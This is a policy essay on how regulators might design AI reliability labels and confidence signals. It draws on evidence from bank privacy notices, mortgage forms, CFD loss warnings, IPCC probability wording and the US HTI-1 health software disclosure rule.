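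Some notices were also evasive. *Consumer Privacy* (2020), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes vague assurances that banks didn't share information widely, which drew attention away from what they did share. An AI firm could likewise draw attention away from "outputs may be inaccurate" by surrounding it with sentences about its commitment to accuracy.

Federal agencies began designing a model form in 2004 and issued it in 2009. Its main part is a table of up to seven reasons a bank might share a customer's information, such as marketing by other companies. For each reason, the bank states whether it shares information and whether the customer can limit the sharing.

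*Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices* (Levy and Hastak, 2008) reports a test that the agencies commissioned. Interviewers in shopping malls in five cities showed 1,032 people notices from invented banks that shared different amounts of customer information. Each person saw only one style of notice, compared two banks at a time, chose one and explained why. The last two columns give average scores on factual questions, from −2 (all wrong) to 2 (all right).

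| Style of notice | Chose the bank that shared less, and gave that as the reason | Which bank shares more? | Which bank lets you opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model form with a table | 40.6% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Same content as a bulleted list | 21.1% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Short notice made of regulators' older sample sentences | 25.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Typical bank notice | 12.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The table and the list had the same content, so the layout alone nearly doubled the share of people who chose for a sound reason. Levy and Hastak think the table helped because it showed every kind of sharing, including kinds the bank didn't do. An AI reliability label could copy this with fixed rows for health, law and money. A firm that had never tested its chatbot on legal questions would have to print "not tested" in that row, whereas a firm writing its own label could leave the subject out.

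People who used the model form did badly on the opt-out question. Nearly all their mistakes concerned a bank that offered no opt-out because it shared so little. Levy and Hastak suspect that people took "opportunity to limit or opt out" to mean choosing a bank that shares less, and the body of the form never used the term "opt out". Their explanation is plausible, though they thought of it after seeing the results. The agencies then moved the critical information to the first page to make the opt-out easier to understand, according to Kleimann Communication Group's *Financial Privacy Notice*.

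Participants rated all four styles about equally easy to read and use. A regulator that had only asked people which notice seemed clear would have missed the differences.

The test also shows what people can understand when an interviewer hands them a notice and asks about it, which is very different from receiving one in the post at home. GAO found that few customers opt out. Three banks reported rates below 5%, and three others reported rates between 7% and 32%. Most of Levy and Hastak's participants disliked banks sharing their information with outside companies, so satisfaction with the sharing probably doesn't explain the low rates.

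The common form also had a benefit that didn't depend on customers reading it, because a computer program could read notices that all had the same layout. Cranor, Leon and Ur, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, searched for the notices of 19,329 financial institutions and found 6,191, according to Vice's *New Bank Privacy Tool Exposes Opaque, Possibly Illegal Sharing Policies* (2016). About 100 institutions reported sharing information for purposes where the law requires an opt-out, but stated that customers had none. The researchers had contacted some such institutions in an earlier round, and a few replied that their notices misstated their practices. The researchers also built a website where people could compare banks in their area.

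The same would be possible with AI error rates if every firm published them in the same fields. If the rule required only "clear and conspicuous" wording, someone would have to read each firm's page and work out whether they all meant the same thing by "accuracy".

### Mortgage forms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tested its redesigned mortgage forms even more thoroughly. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) describes hour-long sessions in which 858 people answered questions about sample loans. People using the new forms answered 76.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.3% for people using the old ones. On questions about comparing two loan offers, the figures were 81.4% and 57.3%. The overall gain was about the same for experienced borrowers as for people who had never had a mortgage or hadn't had one recently.

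Regulators prescribed both the old and the new mortgage forms, so this comparison shows that a fixed format can be bad for decades and that testing can make it much better. It doesn't show that a fixed format beats firms' own wording. If a legislature wrote an AI label into law without testing it, the label might be closer to the old forms.

The participants also had nothing else to read, unlike borrowers at a real closing, who face the stack of forms that Ben-Shahar and Schneider described.

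### The share of traders who lose money

European brokers that sell contracts for difference (CFDs) have to publish a figure similar to an AI error rate. A CFD is a bet on the price of a share, a currency or a commodity, and the customer puts down only part of the amount at stake. With leverage of 30 to 1, a deposit of €1,000 controls a €30,000 position, so a price move of about 3.3% against the customer wipes out the deposit.

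Since August 2018, brokers selling contracts for difference (CFDs) have had to print the percentage of their own retail accounts (those of ordinary investors) that lose money on them. ESMA (2018), the EU's markets regulator, set the exact words of the warning, required type at least as large as most of the surrounding text, and wrote a shorter version for places where the full one wouldn't fit. Brokers must recalculate the percentage every three months, using results from the previous 12 months.

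Several details of the calculation close loopholes:

- The broker leaves out accounts that held no CFD during the year. If 300 of 1,000 accounts were idle and 520 of the other 700 lost money, the figure is 74%, not 52%.
- Open bets count at their current value. A customer who has made €200 on finished trades but is €500 down on an open one counts as a loser.
- Fees count as losses, so a €50 profit that cost €60 in charges is a loss.
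- Deposits and withdrawals don't count, so a customer can't turn a losing account into a winning one by adding money.

A broker with no customers in the past year had to print an industry range of 74–89%. A similar rule would be useful for AI because if a firm with no test results had to show the error rates typical of its kind of product, any firm that expected to do better would have a reason to get tested.

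The CFD loss calculation is harder to copy for chatbots, because a broker's records already show who lost money, while someone has to decide whether each chatbot answer was right. The CFD figure also covers every active retail account, whereas an AI firm scored on a particular set of test questions could prepare for them.

The published share of accounts that lose money differs between brokers. Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds*, citing a comparison site's study, gives about 68% for IG and CMC Markets, 76% for Plus500 and more than 81% for Swissquote. But a broker that attracts experienced traders may report a lower figure without being any better for a beginner. The percentage also doesn't show how much people lose. Finance Magnates' *ESMA's 'Loss-Making' Numbers Are Misleading* points out that someone who lost one dollar counts the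 same as someone who lost ten thousand. National regulators had found average losses ranging from €1,600 to €29,000 per customer, according to *Trading is a losing game*, an audit of CFD trading apps. An AI error rate likewise doesn't show how serious the errors are, since a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose each count as one error.

### Did the warning change what traders did?

The same ESMA decision set leverage limits ranging from 30:1 to 2:1, made brokers close losing positions early, capped customers' losses at the money in their accounts and banned bonuses for trading. These measures began on the same day as the warning, so the leverage limits alone could explain any later fall in customers' losses. Traders may also have responded to the limits by betting on more volatile assets, a possibility Pelster (2024) set out to test. That would make a before-and-after comparison even harder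 to interpret.

Experiments can separate the effect of the warning from that of the limits, but the ones on CFD warnings are small or involve no trading. In *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018) showed British adults a social media advert and a web page for an invented CFD product, with either a typical existing warning or a proposed new one. The new web page warning improved people's understanding of the risks on two of three measures, but the study didn't have participants trade.

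Santorsola, Caferra and Morone (2021), in *The salience of Informed Risk*, measured choices by offering 177 Italian business students ten rounds of lotteries, or a small fixed sum for leaving. The warning was that the situation was risky and students should choose responsibly. It did not include a loss percentage.

| When students saw the warning | Students | Left the game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 46 | 19.5% |
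| Once, at the start | 53 | 12.5% |
| After every choice | 78 | 38.5% |

A single warning at the start had no detectable effect, while the repeated warning roughly doubled the share who left. The repeated version also let students reconsider each choice, so the pause may have mattered as much as the words. The researchers assigned students to groups by surname, which isn't properly random.

Leaving may also have been a mistake. Students who left received 10 units, while the prizes for staying ranged from 2.5 to 96.25. That range matches a standard economics game in which the safer lottery never pays less than 40. If this version kept the usual proportions, the warning led students to take 10 units when they could have been sure of at least 40, much as a general notice can make people reject right answers.

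Still, the timing result matters for CFDs. Santorsola and colleagues point out that brokers often show the loss percentage on their website but not while customers are trading, especially when they place orders through separate software. A law on AI reliability labels could fail the same way if it covered a firm's home page but not other companies' apps that use its model.

Firms can also move customers outside the rule's scope. The FCA, the British financial regulator, has warned that some CFD firms encourage ordinary customers to register as professionals or send them to affiliates abroad, where they lose protections. Customers no longer classed as retail are also left out of the published percentage. An AI firm could try something similar by classing its heaviest users as "developers".

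The rules have lasted. National regulators replaced ESMA's temporary measure with their own, and in February 2026 ESMA reminded firms that the national rules also cover similar products sold under other names, according to Harneys' *ESMA reinforces investor protection in CFD compliance* (2026).

### What "high confidence" would have to mean

A regulator that required confidence signals would have to choose between words and numbers. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has tried to give words fixed meanings. In its reports, "virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

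Readers don't follow these definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave Americans sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. People took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. They did this even when they could look up the official definitions. Interpretations also varied a lot between people, partly according to their views on climate change.

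When the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers' estimates moved closer to the official meaning, agreed more with one another and differed more clearly from term to term. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages, so the misreading is unlikely to come from the quirks of one language.

Users could misread "high confidence" in the same way if an AI firm displays it without a number, and they also disagree about what the firm is confident of. The climate panel adds to the confusion by using "high confidence" to describe the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts, not a probability, so its scientists can have high confidence that something is unlikely. If each AI firm defined the phrase for itself, one might use it for answers that are right 75% of the time and another for answers that are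 right 98% of the time.

A regulator could set standard confidence phrases, assign each a numerical range, and require the two to appear together, as in "High confidence: at least 90 in 100 answers like this are right". None of the displays that Warren and colleagues tested combined a word with a numerical range, so the effect on chatbot users is unknown. The climate studies measured only how people interpreted a sentence, not what they did in response.

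The boundaries of the range also matter. In the earlier example, a two-minute check was worthwhile for any answer less than 96.7% likely to be right. A "high confidence" range starting at 90% would include both answers the user should check and answers they should accept. A range starting at 97% would suit that user better, but someone asking about a drug dose would need a higher starting point. Fixed words work best when most users face similar stakes, which is more true of a tax assistant than of a general chatbot.

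### The American rule for health software

The United States has already tried a fixed list of disclosures for AI, including software that hospitals use to predict outcomes such as which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In December 2023 the federal office for health technology finalised a rule called HTI-1. From January 2025, it required developers of certified health-record systems to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied.

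The list covered the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, the patients in its training data, and how accurate and fair it was in tests. Developers could mark some items, such as results from outside data, as unavailable, but the mark had to be visible, just as a bank must fill in every row of the privacy table. The list was for hospital staff, and the rule gave patients no right to the information.

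HTI-1 specified the topics developers had to cover but let them choose the metrics. One developer could report how well its sepsis tool separated sick patients from healthy ones, while another could report the share of its tool's alarms that were correct. A hospital comparing the two tools would not have known which was better, even though both developers had covered the required topic.

In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the requirement. The proposal, HTI-5, was part of a wider drive to cut regulation, and the office argued mainly that fewer certification duties would lower developers' costs and leave them freer to build new products. A proposed rule has no legal effect until the agency finalises it.

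The cost of providing 31 items per tool is a fair objection. But the duty had applied for less than a year when the proposal came out, and hospitals often take longer than that to choose software. To judge the benefit, the office would need to know how often staff opened the information and whether any hospital rejected or restricted a tool because of it. Health-record software can count page views automatically, so a future rule could require developers to report them from the first day.

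The page could still be useful if few doctors opened it, because a buyer who reads it once can protect every patient in the hospital. But low readership among doctors would be a good reason to cut the list to the few items that buyers use.

### How a fixed format goes wrong

HTI-1 faced repeal early, but the more common danger is that a format goes unchanged for too long. By 2020 the bank privacy form was more than ten years old, and GAO concluded that it might be out of date. Regulations listed 24 types of personal information that a bank might collect, but the form had room for six. The CFPB hadn't considered revising the form because it had heard no complaints, and it noted that any change would require a joint decision with other agencies.

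Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected the privacy policies of 2,069 American banks for *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*. About 45% of the banks had more than one policy. Of those, 55%, or about a quarter of all the banks, stated on the standard form that they didn't share data with outside companies for marketing, but disclosed such sharing in another policy.

Many of these forms may be accurate about the information they cover. The law behind them covers information connected with financial products, but data from tracking visits to the bank's website can fall outside it. A customer who reads only the official form therefore gets a wrong idea of what the bank does. An AI label would mislead users in the same way if it covered answers to typed questions but left out the mistakes the firm's assistant made when booking flights and filling in forms.

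Testing a format properly also takes time. According to STC, an association of technical writers, work on the mortgage forms began in January 2011 with ten rounds of interviews. *CFPB Targets August 2015 for Industrywide Mortgage App Simplification* (National Mortgage Professional, 2013) reported that in November 2013 the CFPB set August 2015 as the date for lenders to start using them. The schedule therefore ran for more than four and a half years. If a regulator had started work on an AI label when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and followed the same schedule, firms would begin using the label in mid-2027.

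The CFD warning solves part of this problem by keeping its wording fixed and updating its number every three months, so it stays current without a new law. A regulator could do the same for AI labels by putting the list of test subjects in an annex that it can revise each year.

### Three ways to write the rule

Regulators can require a single format, like the CFD warning, or offer an optional format with legal protection, known as a safe harbour. Banks don't have to use the model privacy form, but a bank that does has met its duty to disclose. GAO found that most banks and credit unions therefore adopted it. They can't improve the form, though, because they lose the protection if they change more than the CFPB's *Appendix to Part 1016* allows.

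The third option is a comprehension standard, which lets firms design their own disclosure but makes them prove that people understand it. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, proposes something like this for labels on AI-generated images and video. Independent testers would measure how many people can explain the label, how many wrongly assume that unlabelled content is verified, and whether people with disabilities can use the label. Firms would publish the results and repeat the tests when they redesigned the product. Irfan would also standardise where labels appear and how they behave.

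European medicine leaflets already use set headings and are tested on readers. Under the official guideline, 90% of readers should be able to find a given fact, such as the dose of paracetamol, and 90% of those should understand it, or 81% overall.

| Rule | Who designs the display? | Can outsiders compare firms? | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory format | The regulator | Yes | It grows old, and fits some products badly |
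| Optional format with legal protection | The regulator, for firms that accept it | Mostly | Firms have little reason to improve on it |
| Comprehension standard | The firm | Only if the figures behind the displays match | Testing every design, and firms that design for the test |

A firm could pass a comprehension test by chance, without making its display any clearer. Suppose 75% of users understand the display, and the firm passes if at least 16 of 20 people tested do. It has about a 41% chance of passing on the first attempt and an 80% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If the test uses 400 people and the same 80% pass mark, the chance of passing on one attempt falls to about 1%. A regulator should therefore require large samples and a record of every attempt.

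The wording of the test questions also affects the results. In Levy and Hastak's study, the notices that contained the term "opt out" scored best on the question that used it. A firm that wrote its own questions could raise its scores by repeating the words on its screen. A user who can explain what "85% confident" means may still accept every answer, so a test of a confidence signal should measure whether people accept right answers and reject or check wrong ones.

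Different kinds of AI disclosure need different designs. A reliability label is mainly useful for comparing products, so the regulator should set how it is calculated, which subjects it covers and how it is worded, as ESMA did for brokers. Voice assistants would need a short version. A general notice is simple enough that a fixed sentence would be sufficient, and firms would not have to argue over what counts as conspicuous.

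Firms need more freedom in how they show confidence, because nobody has yet found a display that works well, and making a poor one compulsory would stop firms from looking for a better one. A regulator could define what the numbers mean and publish an optional display with legal protection. Start-ups could use it and avoid the cost of testing. A larger firm could use its own display if an independent trial showed that it helped users tell right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the official one. If a firm's display did clearly better, the regulator could make it the new official version, so the format could improve without anyone having to complain first.
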